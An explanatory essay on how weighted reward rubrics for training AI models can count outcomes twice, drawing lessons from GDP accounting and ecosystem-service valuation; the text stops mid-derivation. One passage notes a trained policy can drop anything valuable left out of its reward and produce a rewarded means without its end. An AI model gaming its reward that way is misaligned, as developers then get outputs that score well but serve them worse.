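# Double counting in composite AI objectives, and how national and environmental accountants avoid it

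## What it means for a score to count something twice

A composite objective combines several component scores into one number, usually by weighting each score and adding the results. Officials use such numbers to choose between transport schemes, statisticians use them to compare countries, and AI developers use them to train models. The total can double count an outcome, giving it more weight than the designers intended because several components each reflect it. National accountants face the same problem when they measure an economy. If they added up the output of every firm, they would count a car's tires once as output of the tire plant and again in the value of the finished car, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2019) explains in its handbook.

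### Training on a weighted sum

In symbols, the composite is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score an answer gets on one component and each w is that component's weight. In AI training, R is the reward. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs.

Some components are programs, such as a test that checks whether code runs. Some are reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers to predict how people would rate a new one. Others come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to score the answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as this kind of sum. They also point to technical reports suggesting that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 build rubric-like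 criteria into training. In the standard version, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the program divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights, so a perfect answer gets 1 however long the list is.

During training, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a score R. The training program then computes each answer's advantage. In the simplest variant that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is its score minus the group's average, Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G). A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write answers like that one, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

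The weights act as exchange rates between components. If an answer misses one required element, its reward drops by exactly that element's weighted contribution, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains, and the gaps between advantages change in proportion. The total does not show which component earned the points.

### One component too many

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell householders how to restart a boiler. Each answer gets 3 points if its instructions are correct and another 2 if a beginner can follow them. Answer A gives the right steps in jargon too dense for a beginner, so it scores 3. Answer B is easy to follow but sends the householder to the wrong valve, so it scores 2. This is the order the developer wanted.

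Now a colleague adds a third component, "the answer does not confuse the reader", also worth 2 points. An answer passes if a beginner can follow it and fails otherwise. A still gets 3, but B now gets 4.

The extra component raises clarity's weight from 2 points out of 5 to 4 out of 7, so clarity now outweighs correctness even though nobody decided that it should. Dividing by the total weight does not fix this. A's reward still falls from 0.60 to 0.43, and B's rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If these are the only two answers in the group, the average is 0.50 both times, so A's advantage falls from +0.10 to −0.07 and B's rises from −0.10 to +0.07. With the extra component, training makes the policy write more answers like B instead of more like A.

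B's small lead can still change the policy as much as a large one would. Many training programs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. In a group of two, this rescales any gap to the same size.

Counting clarity twice can change the order of two answers only when one is more correct and the other is clearer. Those are the cases the weights are meant to decide. Suppose A beats B on correctness by d₁ and loses on clarity by d₂. Without the duplicate, A ranks higher when w₁d₁ is greater than w₂d₂. With an exact duplicate of equal weight, A needs w₁d₁ to be greater than 2w₂d₂, so the order flips for every pair that falls between those two thresholds. An answer that is better on both criteria stays ahead. If all the answers in a group are equally clear, the duplicate adds the same amount to each score and drops out when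 the program subtracts the average. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* criticizes weighted rubrics in general because a response can miss a critical criterion and win back the reward on easier ones. For pairs between the two thresholds, the developer's original weights prevented this, and the duplicate allows it.

### Four relations between components

Real overlaps are seldom this obvious. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a prompt for writing rubric criteria with the rule that overlap between criteria is harmless but including the same property twice is not. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is hard to tell which overlaps amount to the same property. It helps to distinguish four ways two components can be related.

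The boiler rubric had a restatement, meaning two components that express the same outcome in different words. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a standard guide published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the arithmetic. If two indicators are collinear, meaning they move in lockstep, and enter an index with weights w₁ and w₂, the one dimension they measure has weight w₁ + w₂.

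Two criteria can count the same thing twice even when they use different wording or units. If one criterion gives 2 points for a clear answer and another takes away 2 points for an unclear one, the two answers end up 4 points apart. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) treats such pairs of reward and penalty as potentially overlapping. The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* mentions transport appraisals that list both the number of accidents a scheme would prevent and the money it would save by preventing them. The manual allows officials to look at both figures, provided the overlap is removed before the choice is made.

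Double counting is less simple when two components are separate measurements of one outcome. Suppose two judges each rate correctness, and each rating equals the true correctness q plus that judge's own error, e₁ or e₂. The weighted sum w₁(q + e₁) + w₂(q + e₂) equals (w₁ + w₂)q plus the weighted errors, so correctness again receives both weights. But unlike the second clarity criterion, the second judge is useful, because independent errors partly cancel. *Rubric-Grounded RL* lists this among the benefits of having many criteria.

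The sensible fix is to keep both judges and split the weight between them. If correctness should carry 3 points and each judge gets 1.5, correctness still carries 3, and the typical error in the total is about 2.1 times a single judge's error, down from 3 times when one judge carries all 3 points. If each judge gets the full 3, correctness carries 6. Splitting the weight doesn't reduce errors that both judges make, because a shared error gets both weights, just as correctness does. It also takes work to measure how much of a component is error. *RAR^2* (2026) does this for rubrics by separating stable differences between answers from the noise in a judge's scores for any one answer.

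One component can also be a means to another. Someone might give the boiler model 2 points for citing the manufacturer's manual, because answers that draw on the manual are more often correct. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) summarizes the method of the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who distinguished fundamental objectives, which reflect what truly matters, from means objectives, which help to achieve them. If the manual matters only because it leads to correct steps, the citation points reward those steps a second time, on top of the 3 points they already earn. An answer that gets the steps right and cites the manual scores 5 points, while one that gets the same steps right from memory scores 3. An answer that cites the manual but misreads it still scores 2 points without giving the correct steps.

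When a score rewards a means as well as its end, the policy can learn to produce the means without the end. Two restatements of the same criterion don't carry this risk, because meeting one also meets the other. A flat weighted sum doesn't prevent the problem. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) notes that such a sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores how criteria depend on one another.

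Finally, two components can measure separate outcomes that are correlated. If stronger models write boiler instructions that are both more correct and clearer, the developer's original two components will rise and fall together. This is still not double counting, because the 3 points and the 2 points reward different outcomes, and dropping either component would leave something the developer wants unrewarded.

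*Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a drug company that ranks new compounds by commercial value and unmet medical need. These criteria are correlated, because a serious and widespread disease means both a large need and a large market, so using both can look like double counting. The manual's test is to imagine two compounds that cost the same to develop, promise the same financial return and match on everything else, except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values something besides the money, and both criteria belong in the sum.

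The same test works on answers. If two sets of instructions are equally correct, the developer prefers the clearer one, so clarity is a separate outcome. If two answers are equally correct and clear, a developer who wanted answers to cite the manual only because that helps make them correct does not care which one cites it. Once the developer knows that an answer is correct, a higher mark from a second judge does not make it more valuable. The comparison is impossible for a restatement, because no answer is both easy for a beginner to follow and confusing.

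Statistics alone cannot tell these four relations apart. A correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, can be high under all four. In the JRC's example, an index of e-business readiness, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The JRC leaves open whether the pair should get less weight or whether the two indicators capture different aspects of how firms adopt technology. It says the answer has to come partly from what the index is meant to capture, which any method that corrects weights from correlations alone ignores.

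### Double counting and intention

Whether a rubric double counts depends, by definition, on the weights its developer intended. A developer who thinks clarity deserves 4 points can write one criterion worth 4 or two equivalent criteria worth 2 each. Both rubrics give every answer the same reward, so they have the same effect in training, and neither contains a mistake. The boiler rubric was wrong only because its developer intended clarity to be worth 2. The JRC calls weights "essentially value judgements", and *Multi-criteria analysis* concludes from the drug company's case that nobody can judge double counting objectively, without knowing the values an organization brings to the decision.

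This makes some repetition hard to classify. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that generates criteria from the standpoints of several roles and merges the lists. The system deletes criteria that repeat word for word, because these could distort the judgment, but keeps criteria that are merely similar, partly because agreement between roles can be a sign that a criterion is important. That is reasonable if the number of roles that raise a point is a good measure of how much the point should count, which someone still has to decide.

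Often nobody has decided how much each dimension of a composite score should count. The JRC points out that equal weights on individual indicators give more weight to whichever dimension has more indicators. In a rubric with five equally weighted criteria about style and one about accuracy, style can earn five times as many points as accuracy, whether or not anyone would have agreed to that ratio.

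Asking people for their weights does not fully settle the matter either. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues review research on what decision analysts call the splitting bias in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. When an analyst splits one objective into two, its total weight can go up even though the two parts contain no new information. So the list of components can influence the same intended weights that one would use to check it. A developer who wants a reliable check probably has to decide how much each outcome is worth before writing the criteria.

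National accountants have an advantage here because they agree beforehand on what their total should measure. They define a final good as something people value for its own sake within the boundary of the account. An intermediate good is something a producer uses up in making a final good, and its value is already included in the value of that final good. The tires on a new car are intermediate, so accountants count the car but not the tires. They can reach the same total by adding up each producer's value added, which is its output minus the inputs it bought and used up.

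Whether a good is final or intermediate depends on its use. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a bottle of wine, which is a final good when a consumer buys it and an intermediate good when a restaurant buys it to sell with a meal. Similarly, whether a component of a reward is a means or an end depends on what the developer wants. Citing the manual is only a means for a developer who wants correct steps. A developer who also wants householders to be able to check the steps may value the citation in its own right, and then the score should include its 2 points. For a developer who cares only whether the boiler starts, correctness and clarity are both means.

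## A loaf of bread in the national accounts

A farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100. The miller grinds it into flour and sells the flour to a baker for 160, and the baker sells bread to households for 300. For simplicity, this example assumes that the farmer buys nothing and that all of this happens within one year.

The farmer, miller and baker have total sales of 560, but the bread that households buy is worth only 300. The price of the flour includes the cost of the wheat, and the price of the bread includes the cost of both the wheat and the milling. Adding up the sales therefore counts the farmer's 100 three times, the miller's extra 60 twice and the baker's extra 140 once (300 + 120 + 140 = 560). If total sales were a composite objective, the farmer's work would have a weight of 3, the miller's a weight of 2 and the baker's a weight of 1. Nobody chose these weights, which depend only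 on how early in the chain each person works.

Accountants can give each producer a weight of 1 in two ways. They can count only the bread, the one final good here, which gives 300. Or they can add up each producer's value added, which is 100 for the farmer, 160 − 100 = 60 for the miller and 300 − 160 = 140 for the baker. This also gives 300. Gross domestic product (GDP) is this total for a whole country.

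Having both methods is useful because they require different information. A statistician can work out the miller's value added from the miller's books alone, whether the flour went to a baker or to a family. To count final goods, the statistician has to know who bought the flour and what they did with it.

### Unsold flour

Now suppose the baker buys only 120 of flour and still sells 300 of bread. The other 40 of flour is still in the miller's store at the end of the year. Value added is 100 for the farmer, 60 for the miller and 300 − 120 = 180 for the baker, a total of 340. Bread sales are still 300, so the two methods seem to give different totals.

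The missing 40 is the flour in the store. The miller produced it this year, but its value is not yet included in the price of any bread. Accountants therefore count an addition to stocks as a final use, which brings total final uses to 300 + 40 = 340. For the same reason, they record the miller's output as the 160 produced rather than the 120 sold.

The entry has to reverse when somebody uses the flour. Suppose the baker buys the 40 of flour next year and turns it into bread worth 75. Households spend 75 more, but stocks fall by 40, so final use goes up by 35. The miller's sales of 40 and the fall in stocks of 40 cancel out because the miller made nothing new. The baker's value added is 75 − 40 = 35, so over the two years the accounts count the flour once.

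US statisticians make the same subtraction. In the second quarter of 2026, American businesses drew down their inventories at an annual rate of about $51 billion in 2017 prices, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. Some of what buyers bought that quarter had therefore already been included in GDP for earlier quarters.

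Flour in a store at the end of the year is a final good only because the account stops then, before any producer has used it up. So the boundary of an account includes a period of time as well as a list of activities, and moving the end date can turn a final good into an intermediate one.

### Why the two totals agree

For a whole economy, statisticians record who makes and who uses each product in a pair of supply and use tables. The supply table for this economy is short, because each producer makes one product: 100 of wheat, 160 of flour and 300 of bread. The use table has a row for each product and a column for each user. For the year with the unsold flour, with value added and output written underneath, it looks like this:

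| | Farmer | Miller | Baker | Households | Stocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flour | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Inputs used up | 0 | 100 | 120 | | | 220 |
| Value added | 100 | 60 | 180 | | | 340 |
| Output | 100 | 160 | 300 | | | 560 |

Each product's row shows where the product went, and each producer's column shows what went into the producer's output. The households and stocks columns record the final uses.

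The general proof needs only these two ways of reading the table. Let S(p, j) be the amount of product p that producer j makes, U(p, j) the amount of product p that producer j uses up, and F(p) the final use of product p. Everything that somebody makes has to go somewhere, so for each product

Σⱼ S(p, j) = Σⱼ U(p, j) + F(p)

The value added of producer j is output minus inputs:

V(j) = Σₚ S(p, j) − Σₚ U(p, j)

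Add up the second equation over all producers, and then use the first:

Σⱼ V(j) = Σₚ Σⱼ S(p, j) − Σₚ Σⱼ U(p, j) = Σₚ F(p)

Total value added equals total final use because intermediate sales cancel out. Each one is added as part of the seller's output and subtracted as part of the buyer's inputs.

For the same reason, the number of firms doesn't affect total value added. If the baker in the original chain splits into two companies, one that makes dough and sells it for 220 and one that bakes it, total sales go up from 560 to 780, although the bread is the same. Value added is now 100 + 60 + 60 + 80, which is still 300. In general, when a company splits into two and the first sells an amount m to the second, total output and total inputs both rise by m, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the three original businesses merged instead, sales would fall to 300, the same as value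 added. In a simple chain with prices p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, the sum p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) equals the last price, pₙ, because the earlier prices cancel. Some reward terms in AI training cancel along a path in the same way.

Total sales behave like the boiler rubric, where a second clarity criterion raised the weight on clarity.

Adding up value added works even when the producers don't form a chain, so accountants don't have to decide whether the miller comes before or after the baker. If the miller buys bread worth 10 for the staff canteen, the miller's value added falls to 50, and the total becomes 100 + 50 + 140 = 290, which is the value of the bread left for households.

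If the miller buys the 100 of wheat from abroad, domestic value added is only 60 + 140 = 200. Statisticians get the same figure by subtracting the imports from the 300 of bread. They also have to adjust for taxes that make the buyer's price differ from what the seller receives, because the proof holds only if each purchase has the same value in both firms' books. Invoices record most of the information needed for these calculations, but a rubric has no similar record of how much of a correct answer's value came from reading the manual.

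In practice the totals don't match exactly either, because statisticians estimate them from different records. Value added ends up as somebody's income, mostly wages and profits, so BEA can also estimate the national total from incomes, as gross domestic income. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) gives growth of 2.2 percent for GDP and 2.6 percent for gross domestic income, both at annual rates and adjusted for prices, and an average of 2.4 percent. GDP and gross domestic income are two measurements of one quantity, like the ratings from the two judges who each rate correctness.

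### Gross output and GDP in the United States

The national counterpart of the bread chain's 560 is gross output. BEA's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) explains that gross output mainly measures industries' sales, including the sales to other industries that GDP leaves out.

In the second quarter of 2026, the gross output of private industries was $50.05 trillion at an annual rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026), and the St. Louis Fed's matching series for government adds $6.10 trillion. Industries used up $23.59 trillion of the combined $56.15 trillion as inputs (St. Louis Fed, *Intermediate Inputs by Industry*, 2026), leaving $32.56 trillion as value added, or GDP. Gross output was therefore about 1.7 times GDP, not far from the ratio of almost 1.9 in the bread chain. These are the latest figures that allow the comparison. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate)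 and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) covers the following quarter, but industry figures come out with the third estimate, which is due on December 23.

The two measures can also grow at very different rates. In that second quarter, BEA found that real gross output grew at an annual rate of 5.0 percent while real GDP grew at 2.2 percent. In current dollars, gross output rose by about $1.62 trillion from the quarter before, and $0.96 trillion of that was extra intermediate inputs. Someone who used gross output to measure what the country had to consume or invest would have thought the economy was growing more than twice as fast as it was.

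The economist Mark Skousen has argued since 1990 that gross output deserves a place beside GDP, because GDP doesn't show the supply chain. The Skousen Report's *Good Sign* (2026) quotes Dale Jorgenson, Steve Landefeld and William Nordhaus, who wrote that gross output is "the natural measure of the production sector" and that a complete set of accounts needs both measures. That seems right, since a miller can judge how busy the flour trade is from flour sales, even though they include the value of the wheat. Skousen also uses gross output for forecasting, and treats it as a sign of expansion when it grows faster than GDP. Whether that works is an empirical question that the problem of double counting doesn't settle.

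But a gross total depends on choices that do not affect value added. Suppose a supermarket buys the bread for 300 and sells it for 390. BEA counts only the margin of 90 as the supermarket's output, so gross output for the whole chain is 650. Skousen thinks the full 390 should count, which would raise the total to 950. Value added is 390 either way. For the United States, the choice changes gross output by more than $11.5 trillion, and it can also change the forecast. For the first quarter of 2026, The Skousen Report put growth in real gross output at 1.7 percent on BEA's definition and 2.8 percent on Skousen's, while real GDP grew 2.1 percent. Skousen treats gross output growing faster than GDP as a sign of expansion and slower growth as a sign of trouble ahead, so the two definitions led to opposite forecasts.

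The argument gets weaker when Skousen uses gross figures to compare the importance of different kinds of spending. The Skousen Report puts business-to-business spending at $36.1 trillion in the last quarter of 2025 and consumer spending at $21.4 trillion, and concludes that business drives the economy. In the bread chain, businesses spend 260 on each other's products and households spend 300. After the bakery splits in two, businesses spend 480 and households still spend 300, although nothing about what drives the bread trade has changed. The ratio partly reflects how many times goods change hands before reaching the customer, and a developer would have no reason to want a weight in a reward to depend on that.

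### Ovens, oil wells and the 2025 rules

Machines are harder to classify than flour. Suppose the baker buys a new oven for 100 from a maker who buys no inputs. Accountants count the oven as a final good, under investment, because most of its useful life will remain when the year ends. They do so even though the baker wants it only for making bread, which would seem to make it an intermediate good, like the tires on a car. The oven raises GDP for the year from 300 to 400.

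Suppose the oven lasts five years and loses 20 in value each year. GDP over those years totals 400 + 4 × 300 = 1,600, but households have eaten 1,500 worth of bread and the oven is now scrap. The price of the bread had to cover the cost of the oven, so GDP has counted the oven twice, once when the baker bought it and again, a little each year, in the bread.

So GDP does double count over any period long enough for machines to wear out. Accountants can remove the overlap by subtracting depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose as producers use them. This gives net domestic product, which in the example is 380 in the first year and 280 in each of the next four, or 1,500 in all.

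The international rulebook for these decisions is the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, replacing the one from 2008. A late draft appears in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024). The draft's production chapter states that value added "ought to be measured net" because wear on capital is a cost of production. It still provides for the gross measure, partly because depreciation can be hard to estimate and partly because policymakers have long used gross figures.

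The main change to value added is that accountants now deduct depletion as well as depreciation to get from gross to net. Depletion is the value that a natural resource loses when a producer extracts it. Under the 2008 rules, accountants deducted only depreciation. For example, if a company sells 50 of oil from its own field after buying 10 of inputs, its gross value added is 40. If its equipment loses 5 in value and the field loses 15, its net value added is 35 under the 2008 rules and 20 under the new ones.

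The old rules recorded the loss in a separate account for changes in assets, so it never reduced the income that the oil company or the country seemed to earn from production. A country could sell off its oil and look as if it were living on what it produced. The new rules correct this only in the net figures. GDP is gross, so extraction adds as much to it as before.

Subtracting depletion also corrects a different kind of error from subtracting depreciation. The baker's oven entered GDP when its maker produced it, so subtracting its wear removes a second count. Nobody produced the oil, so it never entered GDP as an investment, and subtracting its loss adds a cost that the accounts had left out. A developer reviewing a reward needs to look for both kinds of error.

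The new edition also moves part of the production boundary. The UK Statistics Authority's draft clarifies that electricity from a household's own solar panels counts as production, even if the household uses all of it. Data that a firm collects and keeps using now counts as a produced asset, so spending on it can count as investment. Purely natural processes are still excluded, so fish farming is production but the growth of wild fish in international waters is not. Environmental economists have had to work out separately which of nature's contributions are final.

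### Where accountants draw the line

Ovens are an easier case than some others because an oven is visibly still there in January. The table below adds four things to the original bread chain, one at a time. In each case the bread still sells for 300 and the new supplier buys no inputs.

| What happens | Total if it is an input to the bread | Total if it is final | What accountants do |
|---|---|---|---|
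| The baker buys an oven for 100 | 300 | 400 | Final |
| The baker pays a laboratory 30 to develop a recipe | 300 | 330 | Final since the 2008 rules |
| An inspector checks the bread, at a cost of 20 | 300 | 320 | Input if the baker pays, final if the government provides it free |
| The bakery's staff travel to work, at a cost of 10 | 300 | 310 | Input if the baker hires a bus, final if the staff buy train tickets |

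Before the 2008 edition, accountants treated a firm's research spending as an input, like electricity. They now count it as investment because a recipe, like an oven, can be useful for years. When BEA adopted the change in 2013, it raised its published GDP figures, including those for past years, although the amount of research done had not changed.

Because the government supplies most of its services to the public for free, accountants value them at what they cost to provide and treat most of them as final. But many of these services help firms produce things. Courts enforce the baker's contracts, and the miller's trucks use public roads. To the extent that the price of bread already reflects these services, counting them as final counts them twice. The convention means accountants don't have to divide a road's services between the miller and families driving to the beach, which would be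 very difficult.

Value added and final use agree in every row of the table, whether accountants treat the recipe as an input or an investment. If it is an input, the baker's value added falls by 30, the laboratory adds 30, and both totals stay at 300. If it is an investment, both totals rise to 330. Accountants therefore can't use the identity to check whether they have separated inputs from final uses correctly. It guarantees only that the total counts each item they classify as final use once.

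### Commuting and defence

Simon Kuznets, who led the work on the first official estimates of US national income in the 1930s, thought spending should count as final only if it does people some good in itself. In 1937 he proposed a version of national income that would leave out armaments, most advertising and much of the cost of city life, such as subways, which he saw as things people had to put up with to make a living. The Department of Commerce, which took over the estimates, instead counted government purchases as final, including defence.

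Economists still disagreed a generation later. In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) built a "measure of economic welfare" to see how much such choices mattered. They took out commuting, which they considered a cost of earning a living, and defence, which they considered a regrettable necessity. They added estimates for leisure and unpaid work at home, and deducted an amount for the unpleasantness of city life. Their measure grew more slowly than the official figures between 1929 and 1965, but it did grow, and they concluded that the progress in the official accounts was not an illusion.

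The argument is hard to fault when applied to defence, because a country that no one threatened would be no worse off without an army. But the same reasoning applies to much more than Nordhaus and Tobin used it for. People who never felt cold would not need heating, and people who never felt hungry would have much less use for bread. Taken far enough, the argument makes almost everything an input to some state of mind that nobody can price.

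National accountants stop much earlier. With few exceptions, such as buying a new house, they treat whatever a household buys as final consumption, whatever its purpose. This gives odd results, as with the train tickets and the bus, but two statisticians working independently will classify the same ticket in the same way. Kuznets's rule comes closer to what people care about, but it leaves far more to the judgment of whoever applies it. A developer deciding whether citations belong in a reward faces much the same choice, but no international body has settled it in advance.

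### The objection that GDP does not measure welfare

Critics often call GDP a poor measure of how well people live, so a reader might wonder why anyone would borrow methods from national accounting. The new SNA largely agrees with the critics. The UK Statistics Authority's draft says that national accounts "are not compiled simply, or even primarily" to show well-being.

Housework is the draft's main example. If families bought the miller's flour and baked their own bread, the flour would become a final good and GDP would be 160, not 300, although people would eat just as well. The draft acknowledges that unpaid cooking, cleaning and care contribute a lot to well-being. It leaves them out because they have little effect on the rest of the economy, they seldom have a suitable market price, and including them would make the accounts less useful for economic policy. Including them would also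 make nearly every adult count as economically active, which would nearly eliminate measured unemployment. The draft encourages countries that want a better picture of material well-being to compile extended accounts that include this work.

This is a good objection to using GDP as a goal, but it is much less damaging to the method, because someone who wants housework in the total can move the boundary and then apply the same rules. The families' baking would count as 140 of value added, the flour would again be an intermediate input, and the total would be 300. Similarly, Nordhaus and Tobin's measure disagreed with the official accounts about what belonged in the total, but it still had to avoid counting anything twice.

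Statisticians can tolerate a boundary that leaves out housework as long as people use GDP mainly to follow the market economy. But a government that set out to maximize GDP could raise it from 160 to 300 by getting every family to give up baking and buy the same bread from a shop. An AI policy is trained to maximize its reward, so a developer who leaves something valuable out of the reward can expect the policy to give it up whenever that raises the score.

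## Clean water and fish as final ecosystem services

GDP leaves out most of what nature does for people, because nobody sells it. The baker's customers pay for the wheat in their bread but not for the rain that watered the wheat. Economists who want to account for nature's contributions have to estimate their values, and they have no invoices to show when one value already includes another.

In 1997, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues made the best-known attempt to put a total value on nature's contributions, in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They sorted the benefits that people derive, directly or indirectly, from ecosystems into 17 ecosystem services, such as food production, pollination and recreation. Drawing on more than 100 earlier studies, they estimated the value per hectare of each service in each kind of environment, from coral reefs to tropical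 forests, then multiplied by the areas and added up the results. The total was $33 trillion a year, about 1.8 times the world's gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) at the time.

### Nutrient cycling in the $33 trillion

Nutrient cycling accounts for $17.1 trillion of that $33.3 trillion total, or 51 percent, according to a table from NCEAS, the California research center where the team did the work. Nutrient cycling is the movement of nitrogen, phosphorus and other elements between water, soil and living things. People mostly benefit from it through the fish, crops and clean water it makes possible, and the same table lists food production ($1.4 trillion), water supply ($1.7 trillion) and recreation ($0.8 trillion) separately. Soil formation, the other obvious background process, adds only $0.05 trillion.

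Without nutrient cycling the total is about $16 trillion, which is less than world GNP. Costanza and colleagues gave this figure themselves, as the bottom of a range that runs up to $54 trillion. To avoid double counting, they tried to distinguish joint products of an ecosystem, which can be added, from different aspects of the same service, which can't. They also warned that valuing each service independently ignored how the services depend on one another.

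Double counting can't be the whole explanation for such a large figure. In the bread chain, wheat can't cost more than the bread for long, because somebody would lose money. But nutrient cycling, the supposed input, is valued at more than the other 16 services together ($16.2 trillion). In estuaries, it accounts for $21,100 of the $22,832 per hectare each year, while food accounts for $521. Either nutrient cycling helps people in ways that the other columns don't include, or the methods behind the columns don't measure value on the same scale. Leaving it out of the total removes any double count, but if it does help people in other ways, the total then omits something they value.

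Costanza and colleagues compared their total with two previous estimates. One came from a model that Costanza had helped to build, which treated seven ecological processes and two economic ones as industries that trade with each other. Such a model can subtract what the processes use up, just as accountants subtract the flour from the baker's output. It valued the net output of the ecological processes at about $34 trillion in 1994 dollars. This is very close to the 1997 total of $33 trillion, but the match is only weak evidence that the total contains little double counting, because the model was crude and used data from around 1970, and two totals can agree because errors cancel. The 1997 total also has gaps as well as overlaps. For example, it includes nothing for deserts or tundra.

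The other estimate was much lower, at $3.4 trillion to $17.6 trillion. It treated ecosystem services as one input to the world's production, along with labor and machines, and counted only their effect on things people buy and sell, so their value couldn't exceed world GNP. Costanza and colleagues expected this method to underestimate their value, because many services reach people without passing through a market.

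### The Millennium Assessment's four categories

The most widely used list of ecosystem services comes from the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a project of more than 1,300 scientists that reported in 2005. *Classifying Ecosystem Services for Economic Valuation* (Ojea, Martin-Ortega and Chiabai, 2010) summarizes its four categories. Provisioning services are products such as timber and drinking water. Cultural services are nonmaterial benefits such as recreation. Regulating services come from ecosystems' control of natural processes, such as slowing floods. All three depend on supporting services, such as nutrient cycling.

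If supporting services matter because the other three categories depend on them, an economist who adds up the values of all four will count supporting services more than once. Many studies therefore leave them out, but this doesn't eliminate double counting, because the other categories overlap too. Fisher, Turner and Morling (2009), in *Defining and classifying ecosystem services for decision making*, give the example of an official deciding whether to convert a wetland, who adds up the values of its nutrient cycling, its regulation of water flow and its recreation. Nutrient cycling and flow regulation both help to provide usable water, and people get recreation from that water.

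In a hypothetical example, anglers would be worse off by 400 a year if a lake lost its fish, and the fish couldn't survive without the wetland upstream. An economist who asks what people would lose without the wetland's nutrient cycling, without its regulated flow of water, and without the fish gets 400 each time, for a total of 1,200. Leaving out nutrient cycling, the supporting service, reduces the total only to 800.

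With bread, accountants could also have got the right total by adding up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other producers. A wetland's contribution to a lake has no sale price, so to work out its value added, an economist would need an ecological model of how much the fish depend on the wetland, and would then have to put a price on that. Counting only final goods is easier, which is why environmental economists have argued so much about what "final" means.

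Ojea and colleagues looked for such problems in 25 studies, published between 1985 and 2009, of what tropical forests in Central and South America do for water supplies. They compared the Millennium categories with a list based on what people finally get from the water. Some studies had valued a process, such as steady stream flow, that would be counted twice if anyone also valued the hydropower it makes possible. Others had valued the quantity and quality of water, which fall into two Millennium categories (provisioning and regulating) even when both matter only because people drink the water.

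The categories can also hide a benefit. A payment scheme in Guatemala covered both steady river flow and less sediment, which count as one regulating service although they help people in different ways. Ojea and colleagues think a single value for the two leads to an underestimate. It may, but a single figure can also cover both benefits correctly, as long as nobody reads it as the value of only one.

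They did not estimate how many dollars the overlaps added, and measurements of that error are hard to find. Measuring it would require a correct total for comparison. The closest figure in the 1997 study is the drop from $33 trillion to $16 trillion, which shows how much of the total depends on nutrient cycling but not necessarily how much was double counted.

A better list of categories would not prevent every double count either, because some come from combining studies done at different scales or with different methods. A study of a forest may include the value of regulating a river, while a study of the valley below includes the value of the water that river supplies to a town. A national total that adds the two can count the forest's contribution twice. Higher house prices near a clean lake can partly reflect the value of swimming there, so adding them to the value estimated from a survey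 of trips to the lake counts some of the same swimming twice.

A related error is to add benefits that people can't have together. A forest may be valuable as fuel wood or as a store of carbon, but burning the wood releases the carbon. Neither value contains the other, so separating intermediate from final goods doesn't prevent this error. The economist has to check that the ecosystem could provide everything in the total at the same time.

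### Boyd and Banzhaf's definition

Boyd and Banzhaf (2007) wanted a definition of ecosystem services that statisticians could use alongside GDP. In *What are ecosystem services?*, they define final ecosystem services as "components of nature, directly enjoyed, consumed, or used to yield human well-being". This follows the approach of GDP, which includes a car but does not count the steel in it separately. When a household drinks clean water from a stream, the account should include the water but not the ecological processes that kept it clean, because the value of the water already reflects them.

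Applying their definition to angling, Boyd and Banzhaf count the lake, the fish population and the natural scenery around the water. They leave out the food web that the fish depend on, because the value of the fish already includes the food web's value. They also leave out the catch, because it depends on the angler's skill, time and equipment as well as on the lake. If anglers bought better tackle, they would land more fish, and an account based on the catch would wrongly show an improvement in nature.

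Boyd and Banzhaf use "components" to mean things and their qualities, such as clean water, and exclude processes, such as water purification. One reason is that ecologists find it much harder to measure a process than its outcome.

Boyd and Banzhaf also insist on keeping the quantity of a service apart from its value. They write the production of something people want as A = A(M, N), where M is an input that people buy and N is an input from nature. In the angling case, let A be the number of fish caught, M the days of boat hire and N the number of fish in the lake, and suppose that

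A = √(M × N)

With 25 boat-days and 400 fish in the lake, the anglers catch 100 fish. Say that each fish they catch is worth 8 to them and that a boat costs 16 a day. One more boat-day would add about 2 fish to the catch, worth 16, so the anglers have no reason to hire more boats or fewer. One more fish in the lake would add about 0.125 to the catch. The value of a fish in the lake is therefore

P_N = (∂A/∂N) × P_A = 0.125 × 8 = 1

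The catch is worth 800, made up of 400 for the 400 fish in the lake and 400 for boat hire. An account that included both the catch and the fish population would total 1,200 because it would count the fish twice.

Nobody pays the anglers for their fish, so an economist may not know the 8. But the price of a boat can stand in for it:

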